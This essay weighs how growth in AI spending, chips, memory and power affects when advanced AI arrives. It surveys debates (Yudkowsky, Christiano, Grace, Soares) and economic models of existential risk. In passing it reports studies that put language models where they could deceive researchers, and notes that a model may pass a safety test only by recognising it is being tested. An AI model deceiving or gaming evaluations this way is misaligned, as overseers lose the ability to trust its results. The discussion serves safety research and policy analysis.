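NVIDIA's money also supports other companies' factories. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that by late October NVIDIA had committed $390 billion to future supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier. About $203 billion of this falls in the year to January 2028, nearly as much as NVIDIA's whole revenue two years before. A supplier with a guaranteed buyer can build a factory at much less risk. NVIDIA's interim chief executive,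 Colette Kress, said the company might also pay some suppliers in advance.

Much of NVIDIA's income comes from the largest cloud companies, which bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products in that quarter. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found in February 2026 that these companies' capital spending had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023. The suppliers also sell to makers of phones and computers, so none of these figures shows the share of a new factory's cost that AI buyers pay.

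### Memory and electricity

A finished AI chip combines a logic die, which does the calculations, with stacks of fast memory. Manufacturers join these parts in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI found that packaging and memory, rather than logic dies, limited AI chip production in 2025. Memory was still a problem in late 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that long-term memory contracts explain most of the latest rise in NVIDIA's commitments, and that demand for its products still exceeds supply. NVIDIA expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8 percent to 71 or 72 percent in the following quarter because it is absorbing higher component and manufacturing costs.

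The earlier example of cheaper memory chips is therefore close to the real situation, and such an advance could now speed up AI even if its inventors were thinking only of phones. The formula for effective compute leaves out this effect because in it, more spending always buys more calculations. When memory is scarce, more spending may just raise the price of memory.

Electricity is a similar general input. The largest AI data centres now need almost a gigawatt, about as much as a million US homes use, according to Epoch AI. The largest known one has the computing power of 1.5 million NVIDIA H100 chips, and a Meta site should have more than twice that by January 2028. Companies can build a gigawatt data centre in about two years. If power stations and transmission lines took longer, developers would have to wait for them or find their own supply.

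AI companies are also increasingly financing these sites for the long term. NVIDIA has provided up to $105 billion in credit support for one data-centre campus in Ohio, which OpenAI will use under 20-year leases. This support is a guarantee, so NVIDIA may never have to pay most of it, but it makes the campus easier to finance.

Electricity may not limit AI as tightly as memory does. Epoch AI thinks the growth in compute, power and spending can continue through 2030.

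A real shortage could have a large effect. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a faster surge in 2023. Training compute has grown at twice that rate. Developers can sustain this for a while by using a larger share of their chips to train one model, or by training it for longer, but not indefinitely. If shortages limited training compute to 2.5-fold growth a year, and algorithmic efficiency still improved 3-fold, the ten-year path would take about 13.6 years.

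That delay is more than four times as long as the delay from halving chip progress. So a general technology that relieves a shortage can matter much more than we would expect from its usual share of growth, unless AI companies would have paid to end the shortage anyway.

### Where the money comes from

Spending is the largest factor in the original calculation, at 45.6 percent, but economic growth accounts for only about 1 percentage point of that. General wealth makes the spending possible, but the world economy grows by about 3 percent a year, and the logarithm of 1.03 is about 1 percent of the yearly total of 2.75. Nearly all the growth in AI spending comes from investors and customers moving money into AI from other uses. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, which is far faster growth than any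 economy has had.

A one-off gain in wealth also does little to bring advanced AI forward while AI is growing this fast. If developers had half as much money at every date, effective compute would be half as large, and at 15.6-fold growth a year they would make up the difference in about three months. In the earlier example, a vaccine that raised world output by 0.1 percent brought advanced AI forward by a week. On the present figures, 0.1 percent more money would bring it forward by about three hours.

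These small numbers measure what a little more wealth adds now, not what wealth has contributed over the past century. A much poorer world might have had no investors willing to risk so much on a single model and too few customers to repay them. The boom might never have started, and its growth rates can't show how long that would have delayed AI.

Spending on AI also cannot keep growing this fast for ten years. If a model cost $300 million to train and costs rose 3.5-fold a year, a model ten years later would cost about $83 trillion, most of the world's present annual output. At some point spending will have to grow more slowly, perhaps no faster than the economy. If it grew by 3 percent a year while the other two rates stayed the same, chips would account for 26 percent of progress. Halving the rate of chip progress would then make ten years of progress take 11.5 years.

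Gains in algorithmic efficiency might also slow if they depend on growing compute. In the extreme case where all of them do, chips would account for 93 percent of progress, and halving the rate of chip improvement would make ten years of progress take almost nineteen. The real effect is probably much smaller, because researchers would still find better data and methods. Slowing the rest of the economy would hardly delay advanced AI if it arrives during the spending boom, but ordinary progress may affect the date much more if the boom ends first.

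## Whether faster growth leaves less time to make AI safe

Developing advanced AI sooner adds to the danger only if safety work doesn't speed up by as much. So anyone who thinks faster growth is dangerous has to explain why it would help AI developers more than it helps the people trying to make AI safe.

Yudkowsky (2013) wrote in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* that he had grown up believing economic growth was a huge part of human welfare. He thought this would still be roughly right if the future were going to be one of steady technological progress. But he expected the future to depend on a race between two kinds of AI. "Friendly AI", the FAI of his title, reliably keeps goals that are good for people, even while it improves itself. Unfriendly AI doesn't, and it could be catastrophic even if nobody meant harm.

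He thought that friendly AI would take more serial work than unfriendly AI, meaning work whose steps must be done in order. For example, nobody can prove a theorem about stable goals until somebody has found the concepts needed to state it. Developers might cobble together an unfriendly AI from many pieces that separate teams could work on at the same time. He also thought that unfriendly AI would probably gain more from raw computing power, which can replace understanding, as Bostrom also argues, but doesn't help someone whose task is to understand the system.

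A growing economy pays for more researchers and more computers, and both would help the dangerous kind of AI more than the safe kind. Yudkowsky wrote that "higher economic growth speeds up time and this is not a good thing", and that he would rather have a deadline of 2055 than 2035. He anticipated the reply that growth also pays for safety research and produces more geniuses to work on it. He answered that growth does the same for the rest of AI, which can make better use of a sudden influx of people.

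In an edit to *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky adds that deliberately slowing the world economy would be a poor use of effort, because the likely effects are very small and many of the methods are risky. He was asking instead whether a good person should avoid chances to help growth that happen to come along. For example, he had thought of writing up some ideas for raising a country's growth, such as a network of robotic electric cars, but felt inhibited about promoting anything that would make everyone worse off if it worked.

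### Breaking a tie

Suppose that building advanced AI takes 1,000 researcher-years, which any number of people can share, and that making it safe takes 25 years however many people help, because each step depends on the one before. With 40 researchers building AI, both jobs finish after 25 years (1,000 / 40). If growth doubles the number of researchers to 80, they finish building AI in 12.5 years, when the safety work is only half done.

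Ordinary growth rates, though less drastic than a doubling, also matter in this example. Yudkowsky asked his readers to compare worlds growing at 1 percent and 4 percent a year. If the number of researchers starts at 40 and grows by 1 percent a year, they finish in about 22 years, compared with less than 18 at 4 percent.

The result depends entirely on the assumption that only one of the jobs can be shared. Suppose safety instead takes 500 researcher-years of work that can be divided freely. A team of 20 would then also need 25 years. If growth doubles both teams, they still finish at the same time, after 12.5 years.

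Real projects are probably a mixture. If a share s of a 25-year project is serial, and doubling the staff halves the time for the rest, the project now takes:

25 × (s + (1 − s)/2) = 12.5 × (1 + s) years

If 60 percent of safety work and 40 percent of AI development are serial, safety work takes 20 years and AI development takes 17.5. Safety work then finishes 2.5 years late, which could still be disastrous but is much less than 12.5 years. If AI development is the more serial of the two, safety work finishes first.

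That last case is plausible. One reader of Yudkowsky's post thought that chip progress was more likely than safety research to be serially limited, because the chip industry already had far more money. A tiny field can usually find useful work for ten more people. Another reader pointed out that institutions such as peer review already let many mathematicians work on problems that look serial. Neither reader, nor Yudkowsky, had a measurement of how serial safety research is.

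### More researchers or faster ones

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, accepted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but thought he had the effect of growth backwards. When an economy grows without its population growing much, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One person can then do in sequence the work that several people would have done side by side. Robotic cars and better coffee lids give a researcher more hours for research. She wrote that growth is therefore more like slowing down time than speeding it up.

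In the example, this means keeping the original 40 AI researchers and making everyone twice as productive. The AI researchers then finish in 12.5 years. The safety researchers also get through each step in half the time, so they finish in 12.5 years too.

Grace is right that growth in output per person need not crowd a field with extra people. But a robotic car might save a researcher an hour a day, which would help far less than thinking twice as fast, and some research steps may take years because ideas need time to mature. She acknowledged that growth might speed up many activities without speeding up thought, though she didn't think this was obviously true. It also matters how money reaches the two fields, because investors who put billions of dollars into AI are mostly buying more chips and staff, which is closer to Yudkowsky's version of growth than to hers.

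### What runs on calendar time

Faster growth can be a problem even if safety work doesn't have to be done in sequence. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who took part in the discussion, imagined that unfriendly AI needs 1,000 units of work and friendly AI needs 2,000, with people doing 10 units a year on unfriendly AI and 1 on friendly AI. Unfriendly AI then arrives in 100 years if the economy doesn't grow, but in about 35 if growth raises both efforts by 5 percent a year.

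People have done only about 100 units of safety work by that point in either case, so faster growth hasn't made them less prepared, but it has given them less time for something to change. Dai thought faster growth might make a helpful change more likely in any given year, but not by enough to make up for having so many fewer years.

Yudkowsky suggested that the change might come from the movement of people worried about AI, which was growing faster than the economy. Suppose that safety work starts at 1 unit a year and grows by 10 percent a year whatever the economy does. It then totals 2,000 units after roughly 55 years, which is well before AI arrives in the stagnant world but about 20 years after it arrives in the growing one. The 10 percent figure is invented, and economic growth probably speeds up such movements to some extent. Another participant called this perhaps the strongest single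 argument that growth is harmful, but added that the argument depends entirely on how strongly the economy's growth affects the movement's, which he didn't know how to measure.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. He argued that growth speeds up nearly everything people are trying to do, but many of the things that go wrong don't speed up as much. Natural disasters don't become more frequent when factories become more productive. Wars and accidents may become somewhat more frequent, but not in proportion to growth. A world that reaches advanced AI in half the time should therefore go through fewer wars on the way.

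So Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about which things happen at a rate that doesn't depend on economic growth. Faster growth is bad news if these are mainly insight and the spread of concern about AI, but good news if they are mainly wars and other shocks.

### Christiano's five claims

Christiano also objected that Yudkowsky's argument depends on five claims all being true. He gave each claim a probability of at most one half and put the chance that all five are true at less than 1 percent. The table shows Yudkowsky's response.

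| Claim the argument needs | Yudkowsky's odds in favour |
|---|---|
| Friendly or unfriendly AI is the most important thing for future welfare | 5:1 to 10:1 |
| AI will arrive quite soon, and relevant work has begun | None; he thought the claim unnecessary |
| Friendliness depends mainly on having a theory of stable goals, and the main difficulty in finding one is that the work is serial | 2:1 to 4:1 for these two claims together |
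| A 1 percent boost to the economy in one year noticeably affects how parallel AI work is | 10:1 or better |

Multiplying Yudkowsky's odds gives the argument a probability between 50 and 66 percent. He complained that anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting it into a long enough list of requirements, and that such a list for the moon landing would have included steps that proved unnecessary. Christiano replied that the argument depends on one specific path, whereas growth could be harmless or helpful in many ways.

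In one psychology experiment on the effect of such lists, people gave a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from natural causes, though the two mean the same. This shows that splitting up a possibility changes people's estimates. The philosopher Nick Beckstead noted in the discussion that it doesn't show which way of asking gives the better answer.

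Much of the gap between the two men comes from the last row of the table. Christiano's claim was about whether one year's growth has an effect large enough to be worth noticing. Yudkowsky thought that if AI determines the whole future, it only matters whether the effect is good or bad. He gave his odds for the weaker claim that a richer world has more AI researchers.

Christiano guessed that, if the argument was right, a lasting 1 percent rise in productivity would make the future 0.1 percent worse, and one year of that rise would make it 0.002 percent worse. He gave the argument a 1 percent chance of being right, so the expected harm from that year is 0.00002 percent. He thought the benefit from a lower risk of war alone was probably several orders of magnitude larger. These are guesses, but it is hard to dismiss his point that some other effect of growth could easily outweigh one this small.

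The growth of AI spending since then strengthens his case. On the previous section's figures, developers with 1 percent more money at every date would reach advanced AI little more than a day sooner. Even if safety research could use none of the extra money, it would have only about a day less to make AI safe.

### Being richer and getting rich sooner

Christiano also expected growth to help in less direct ways. Better education and public discussion would make someone deciding whether to switch on a dangerous system more likely to correctly choose to wait. People who are not fighting a war or trying to prevent social collapse can pay more attention to whether a system is safe. Others in the discussion added that richer people can be more patient, and that stagnation makes politics more bitter.

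Yudkowsky asked how slightly faster growth would lead to a good decision about AI. He argued that the world would face that decision at the same stage of scientific development, but sooner and with less time for thinking that has to be done in sequence. He suggested imagining that the world had reached its 2013 level of development in 2003, and asking whether it would be better able to deal with AI. He also observed that plenty of rich people and friendly countries already existed, and most weren't supporting the policies he wanted.

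His thought experiment removes much of the case for growth. If advanced AI arrives once the world reaches a certain level of wealth and technology, the world will be equally rich at that moment whether growth was fast or slow. So even if rich countries are more cooperative than poor ones, faster growth wouldn't make the world more cooperative when AI arrives. The remaining arguments concern the benefits of growing quickly, rather than of being rich. Christiano's example was that if everything becomes 1 percent more efficient but people age at the same speed, each person gets 1 percent more education in a lifetime. Another participant expected voters in a stagnant democracy to take more technological risks to restore growth, but admitted that the Cold War showed fast growth and bad decisions about technology could occur together.

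The reason for slow growth also matters. A new cold war between the United States and China could slow both economies while speeding up research on military technology, including AI. Yudkowsky agreed that research is such a small part of the world economy that nearly any other influence on it could outweigh the effect of growth. This makes his argument much less useful as a guide to real events, because economies seldom slow down without a cause that also affects research.

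A year later, Christiano (2014), in *On progress and prosperity*, was much less enthusiastic about growth himself. He thought that progress had been enormously good for people and would remain so for the next few generations, but that one could infer little from this about the very long run. He argued that physical limits must eventually slow growth almost to nothing, and that after that, people's lives won't depend on whether their ancestors got rich in one century or the next. Replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would have made the nineteenth century far more pleasant, but the same things would then have happened a hundred years sooner.

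Christiano also distinguished the effects of being wealthy from those of becoming wealthy quickly, and he called the evidence on the latter treacherous. He argued that humanity itself creates almost everything that could permanently ruin the future, so faster progress brings the problems forward at nearly the same rate as the ability to solve them. He thought it matters more whether people's ability to solve problems improves faster than their ability to create them. In the comments, he guessed that progress in the social sciences helps in this respect and that progress in the hard sciences hurts. He found the view painful to hold, because he also thought most people undervalued what progress does for those alive today.

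His two positions are compatible. In 2013 he denied that faster growth does much harm by speeding up AI, and in 2014 he denied that speeding up everything does much lasting good. In both views, the overall speed of growth has only a small effect on whether humanity survives.

### Safety research with real models to study

Yudkowsky wrote when there was no advanced AI to experiment on, and he expected safety to come mostly from theory. As of 2026, much safety research consists of experiments on language models, which many teams can run at once. Researchers put a model in a situation where it could deceive them and record what it does, or they look inside it for the patterns behind a particular answer.

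Nate Soares of Yudkowsky's institute accepted in 2022 that such work is easy to divide among many people. In *A note about differential technological development*, he imagines that safety needs 1,000 researcher-years. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 form four chains of work that take 25 years each. If AI is 26 years away, anything that brings it forward by two years is fatal, even if it gets all 900 parallel researcher-years done, because the chains can't be finished in 24 years.

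Soares counts observing how models behave as parallel work, and finding the right concepts for thinking about minds as serial work. He compares the serial work to Einstein's development of general relativity. A field may have to train a generation on a half-right theory before somebody is both skilled enough and young enough to replace it. If safety needs three rounds of this, he doubts any number of people could finish in five years.

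Some of his readers thought he had the wrong kind of research in mind. One argued that people are bad at reasoning from first principles and make serious mistakes without experiments. Another pointed to how fast engineers work in wartime. The reply was that engineers can divide up a job once they know what they are trying to build, but nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe even in principle. If so, experiments won't help much until somebody has the right idea. But experiments are also a common source of ideas, so the concepts may not all come before the engineering.

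Some experimental work faces a different delay because it can't start until capable models exist. A commenter on Soares's post gave an example from image recognition. People can't make sense of the internal detectors in a small network trained on handwritten digits, but they can understand most of those in a large network trained on ImageNet. Someone who spent twenty years studying small networks might never have learned to interpret a large one. Likewise, nobody could study how models distinguish a test from real use until some models could do it.

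Extra years before capable models arrive do little for research of this kind. Slower growth in the 1990s would have given theorists more time, but experimenters would have had nothing like a modern language model to study. Once such models exist, extra time becomes useful. If a careful study takes eight months and developers release a new model every year, the results arrive while the model is still current. If developers release one every four months, they will have replaced the model twice by the time the results arrive.

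### When AI does the research

Safety researchers now use AI to write code, run experiments and read through other models' answers. This could make safety depend less on the number of human researchers, but AI helps most with work that people could already divide among themselves. Suppose 45 people would take 20 years to do Soares's 900 years of parallel work. If AI makes that work ten times faster, they finish it in two years, but the four serial chains still take 25 years.

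AI changes the result only if it shortens the steps in the chains. A model that reads and calculates faster than a person might also think through a difficult problem faster, much as Grace expected of people with more productive lives. If each step took a fifth of the time, the chains would take five years. But developers can use the same models to build AI. If that work would otherwise have taken 25 years and the models made it ten times faster, it would take two and a half years, and the safety work would again finish too late.

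AI development may also be limited by how well its work can be divided among researchers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers a case where AI systems take over research in general and the number of simulated researchers soars. If methods of dividing up the work improve as fast as the research effort grows, progress keeps accelerating. If they improve more slowly, the acceleration is weaker, and if they improve slowly enough, growth may become faster but not keep accelerating. Yudkowsky's argument assumed that the work of building AI was easy to divide. To the extent that it isn't, extra researchers give AI development less of a lead over safety work.

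Epoch AI also describes gains that don't depend on having more researchers. Each AI system might develop better judgement about which research to pursue, much faster than people can. Both safety and capabilities research could benefit, but safety research may be harder to automate because its results are harder to check. A developer can often tell whether a new training method worked by measuring the model's performance, whereas a model that passes a safety test may only have recognised that it was being tested. This is a reason for concern, but not an estimate of how much either kind of research can be sped up.

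People also disagree about whether slowing AI progress now would make it faster later. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes Christiano's defence of training models on people's ratings of their answers. He argued that avoiding this method would slow progress for a while, but that people would underestimate what AI could do, and change would be faster and more abrupt once they found out. The post argues in response that even slightly faster progress now can bring catastrophe significantly closer, and that small accelerations add up if every safety researcher excuses them this way.

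If safety depends on studying capable models, extra time is most useful between understanding roughly how advanced AI will work and building something far beyond human ability. One commenter on Soares's post guessed that each doubling of this interval might be worth 0.5 to 1 percent of the value of the future. Another doubted the interval would exist, because people might build superintelligence before they understood what it consisted of. Slower economic growth would be an inefficient way to lengthen the interval, since most of the delay would come in the decades before it, when there is less to study.

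## What economic models say about growth and catastrophe

The years before advanced AI arrives give people time to prepare for it, but also expose them to other dangers, including nuclear war and, perhaps soon, engineered pandemics. Christiano made this point about wars in 2013. Economists have since built models that weigh the danger of waiting against the danger of new technology.

The models start from the hazard rate, which is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If the hazard rate at time t is δ(t), adding it up over a period gives the cumulative hazard X, and the chance of surviving the period is S:

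X = ∫ δ(t) dt

S = e^(−X)

A hazard of 1 percent a year for 50 years adds up to 0.5, and e^(−0.5) is about 0.61, so the chance of survival is about 61 percent. This is higher than 50 percent because each year's hazard applies only to worlds that have survived until then. If people got through the dangerous period in 25 years at the same yearly hazard, the total would be 0.25 and the chance of survival would be about 78 percent.

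Getting through a dangerous period faster reduces state risk, which accumulates for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, such as a standoff between nuclear powers. Transition risk comes from taking a step, such as inventing a technology, and is the same however long the world waits before taking it. The distinction goes back to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and much of the disagreement about growth depends on which kind of risk AI poses.

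### Getting through the dangerous stretch faster

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with state risk alone. They write A for the level of technology, which includes vaccines and ways of preventing war as well as weapons, and assume that the hazard rate depends only on A. They can then add up the danger by technology level instead of by year. Each level contributes its hazard rate multiplied by the time the world spends there, and that time is shorter when technology moves faster:

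X = ∫ δ(A) × (1 / speed at A) dA

In the formula for the risk from each level of technology, speed appears only in the denominator. Speeding up all technology equally takes the world through the same levels in the same order, so doubling the speed halves the risk from every level.

Suppose the world faces 50 years at a hazard of 0.2 percent a year, then 50 years at 1 percent, and is safe after that. The cumulative hazard is 0.1 + 0.5, or 0.6, and the chance of survival is 55 percent. If all technology moves twice as fast, each stage lasts 25 years, the cumulative hazard falls to 0.3, and the chance of survival rises to 74 percent.

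People living through the speed-up might well think it was a mistake. Their chance of catastrophe in the first 50 years rises from about 10 percent to 26 percent because the dangerous stage arrives sooner. In slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "illusion of risky growth". But the extra danger is real for anyone who cares mainly about those 50 years, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow down.

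The result also requires a safe period at the end. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain. Acceleration then can't make catastrophe more likely, but it can make it happen sooner. This resembles Ord's case of an end date that moves with progress.

### Why stopping for good is not safe

If technology stops permanently at a level that carries any yearly hazard, the chance of surviving forever is zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard might be much lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and biological dangers of the past century again. If the world were set back this way enough times, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

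This is a good argument against permanent stagnation but a weak one against a pause. At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe would take 693 years of stagnation to reach one half, while a ten-year halt would carry a risk of about 1 percent. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay for business executives, uses the paper to argue against pauses in general, claiming that a pause "merely increases exposure time", but that is true only if nobody uses the pause to reduce the danger.

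### How wealth could buy safety

Nothing in the model so far explains why the hazard should ever fall, and technology may well have raised it up to now. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a government that can sacrifice some consumption for safety, for example by banning a risky industrial process or paying for pandemic detection. If A is now the most that people could consume, and x is the share of it that they do consume:

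consumption = A × x

hazard rate = constant × A^α × x^β

Here α measures how much more dangerous technology becomes as it advances, and β measures how much giving up consumption reduces the danger. In the paper's simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume all the gains, the hazard doubles. If they keep consumption where it was and spend all the gains on safety, x, the share of potential consumption they actually consume, falls by half. The hazard is then multiplied by 2 × (1/2)², which cuts it in half. Spending the gains on safety lowers the hazard only if β is larger than α. Otherwise, people could lower it only by consuming less than they did before.

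Whether the government chooses safety depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer (γ). If γ is above 1, as the economic evidence suggests according to the paper, there is a limit to how good consumption can make life, so a rich society gains little from consuming more and has a great deal to lose by dying.

In the model, the hazard rises while people are poor and the government spends nothing on safety, then falls as they get richer and the government spends more and more. This rise and fall is an existential risk Kuznets curve, named after a pattern in which pollution rises and then falls as countries get richer. Faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner. The prospect of a richer future also makes the government more careful now, because there is more to protect.

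The simulation sets today's hazard at 0.1 percent a year, which matches a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics. In the simulation, the hazard starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of lasting indefinitely. A sudden ten-year leap in all technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

Safety is also very expensive. In the long run of the simulation, technology grows by 2 percent a year but consumption grows by only 0.8 percent, because the rest goes to safety. After a century at those rates, people would be giving up about 70 percent of what they could otherwise consume, and the hazard would still be falling by only 0.4 percent a year.

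Survival also requires growth to continue. If technology grew as a power of time, t^k, instead of by a constant percentage, survival in the simulation would require k to be above 5. Christiano expected physical limits to eventually slow growth almost to nothing, which would make catastrophe certain in this model. This result shouldn't be taken too literally, since a hazard that levelled off at one in a billion a year would still leave humanity with a very long future.

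### When safety keeps to the calendar

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which acceleration is disastrous. The hazard rate is A × x, but x now depends on safety measures that improve on a fixed schedule, whatever happens to technology:

x = 1 / (1 + t)²

A = (1 + t)^k

Multiplying them gives a hazard rate of (1 + t)^(k − 2). If k is below 1, the cumulative hazard over all future time is 1 / (1 − k). With k at 0.25, that is 1.33, and the chance of survival is 26 percent. Faster technological progress that raises k to 0.5 increases the cumulative hazard to 2 and lowers the chance of survival to 14 percent. At k = 1.5, the hazard rate falls so slowly that the cumulative hazard is infinite, and the chance of survival is zero.

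The economists' theorem applies only when progress on safety speeds up as much as everything else. Yudkowsky's argument about serial work concerns a world where it doesn't, so the theorem doesn't contradict his argument.

So the theorem applies better to vaccines than to GPUs. It also doesn't show that speeding everything up is better than choosing what to speed up. According to the paper, promoting vaccines while discouraging technologies for engineering pathogens may well do more good than changing the pace of all research.

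### Russian roulette

In the economist Charles Jones's 2016 "Russian roulette" model, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe it, each new technology makes people richer but carries some chance of killing everyone. If ten inventions each carry a 1 percent risk, the chance of surviving them all is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent, whether they take ten years or a hundred. Stopping after five would raise the chance of survival to about 95 percent.

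Stopping technological progress for good is the safest option if all the risk is transition risk, although it is fatal if all the risk is state risk. Slowing progress without stopping it doesn't reduce the total transition risk, because people still go through the same number of dangerous transitions.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner extend the model by making the yearly hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed halves the time the world takes to make a given amount of progress and multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ. If ζ is 1, these effects cancel, as in Jones's model. If ζ is 2, the total risk doubles; ζ could be that high perhaps because laboratories start new experiments before they have learned from the last ones. If ζ is 0.5, the total risk falls by 29 percent.

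Safety spending can strengthen the case for acceleration, because some precautions cover many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens costs about the same whether one risky laboratory is operating or ten. But each laboratory needs its own protective equipment, and the paper warns that its model exaggerates the savings from running experiments at the same time.

In their December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". But a positive rate can still be lower than today's. Suppose that at the present speed the world needs 50 years to reach safety, with a state hazard of 0.1 percent a year and a transition hazard of 0.4 percent a year, and that ζ is 2. The chance of survival is then 78 percent at the present speed, 82 percent at half of it, and 59 percent at a tenth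 of it. In this case people should slow down by half, but not much further.

2PM quotes a passage from the revision stating that the safest growth rate remains positive as long as there is any state risk. The essay itself then claims that slower progress is safer only "under extremely narrow conditions". The quoted passage doesn't support that claim, as the example shows.

### How much AI risk a faster crossing is worth

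Real decisions involve both kinds of risk. If the same 50 years at 1 percent a year end with a one-off 10 percent risk from building advanced AI, the chance of survival is 0.61 × 0.9, or about 55 percent. If people build it after 25 years instead and it is no more dangerous, the chance is 70 percent.

Haste may make AI more dangerous, though. If h is the yearly hazard from everything else, acceleration pays as long as:

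1 − (AI risk if fast) > (1 − AI risk if slow) × e^(−h × years saved)

If h, the annual risk from other dangers, is 1 percent, reaching advanced AI 25 years sooner is worthwhile unless it raises the AI risk from 10 percent to about 30 percent or more. That threshold is much lower when the other dangers are smaller.

| Yearly hazard from everything else | AI risk at which saving 25 years stops paying |
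|---|---|
| 1 percent | 30 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 12 percent |
| 0.034 percent | 10.8 percent |

The last row spreads the 1 in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics evenly over a century. The result is probably somewhat low because it leaves out nuclear war and other dangers. The 0.1 percent in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, by contrast, covers all man-made catastrophes, including those from AI, so the figure without AI should be lower.

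At 0.1 percent, a year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the AI risk from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. Someone who thinks an extra year of safety research would reduce the risk by at least that much should prefer to wait, though slowing general growth would be an inefficient way to gain that year.

### How much danger people should accept for wealth

These calculations treat survival as the only goal. In the 2024 paper "The AI Dilemma", Jones considers how much existential risk people should accept for faster growth. According to *AI acceleration*, a Faster, please! newsletter article that favours faster progress, Jones finds that people who care a lot about risk should be very cautious, and that even infinite wealth might not justify the risk.

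The formula that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use for the value of consumption helps explain this. If γ is 2, a year of life is worth 1 − 1/C, where C is consumption measured in multiples of the level at which life is barely worth living. For someone with a C of 5, a year is worth 0.8, and infinite wealth would raise that only to 1, so this person should accept at most a 20 percent chance of death in return for unlimited riches. If γ is 3, the maximum risk falls to 4 percent. If γ is 1, the value of consumption has no upper limit, so enough of it could justify almost any risk.

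Jones makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer. If AI doubled the number of years this person had left, at the same standard of living, a risk of up to 50 percent would be acceptable whatever the value of γ. But this calculation counts only the person making the choice and leaves out everyone who might have been born later if humanity had survived. Anyone who gives those lives much weight should accept far less risk.

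Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers what happens if nobody can buy safety. In one of its scenarios, AI runs the world and does nothing to reduce existential risk. The hazard rate then rises with consumption towards a limit m:

hazard rate = m × (1 − e^(−b(C − 1)))

where b sets how quickly it gets there. Faster growth therefore raises the hazard. If risk aversion, which plays the same part here as γ, is above 1, a planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow. At 1 or below, the planner tolerates much more, and more again when growth is faster.

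In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people with γ above 1 avert catastrophe because, as they grow richer, they value additional consumption less and spend more on safety. In Growiec and Prettner's scenario, the same people would reject the technology, because growth no longer gives them a way to make it safe. The belief that wealth will protect humanity from AI therefore depends on people still being in control when they become rich.

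### Would governments actually pay?

The philosopher David Thorstad complained in 2022 that people mostly assert, without a strong defence, that humanity is living through a temporary "time of perils". He also criticised an early draft of the growth model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their present model withstands his criticism. It does at least explain why the danger might pass, since in the model people choose safety once they are rich, but it doesn't show that real people do so.

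Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments spend far too little on preventing existential catastrophe, even by standard cost-benefit analysis. Ord estimated that, as of 2020, the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on such prevention, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates what the world gives up for safety, because it omits both regulation and spending on smaller disasters that also makes large ones less likely.

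*Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about an earlier version of the model, gives a reason to expect too little safety spending. Reducing existential risk is a global public good, so a country that pays for it gets only part of the benefit. A rough calculation from the paper's formulas suggests that if each government counted only a tenth of the benefit of its safety spending, serious spending would start about 75 years later than in the simulation, and the yearly hazard would peak at more than four times the original level.

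That would be terrible, but it wouldn't by itself make growth harmful. If governments spend too little but still spend more as people get richer, the hazard still depends only on the level of technology, and moving faster still reduces the total risk. Moving faster increases the total risk when it causes safety policy to fall behind, as in the example with a fixed schedule. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can overturn their conclusion, but reply that the failure would have to be severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefit of reaching safety sooner.

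In a 2019 draft that preceded the joint paper, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe may be impossible to avert, even with good policy, if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and research has rapidly diminishing returns. The main analysis excludes this possibility by assuming that β is larger than α.

### Where AI fits the models badly

AI poses both state risk and transition risk. A model could act against its developers' intentions in any month it is in use, which is a state risk, while training a much stronger model with unknown properties is a transition risk. *Faster, please!* supposes that developing AI safely takes ten steps, and argues that taking them in five years instead of twenty reduces exposure to danger. That is right if the danger comes from the time between steps, but going faster doesn't reduce danger that comes from the steps themselves, and it increases that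 danger if developers learn less from each step.

The wealth effect is also too slow to help much if AI arrives soon. At 2 percent growth, people are about 22 percent richer after ten years, which would not change their attitude to safety much. AI could make them rich much faster, but only after developers have taken some of the most dangerous steps.

AI spending is growing much faster than the economy, so the boom is also a poor example of all technologies speeding up together. *Faster, please!* ends by suggesting that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all, but a theorem about speeding up every technology at once can't establish that. Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more careful, stating that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since growth reduces risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

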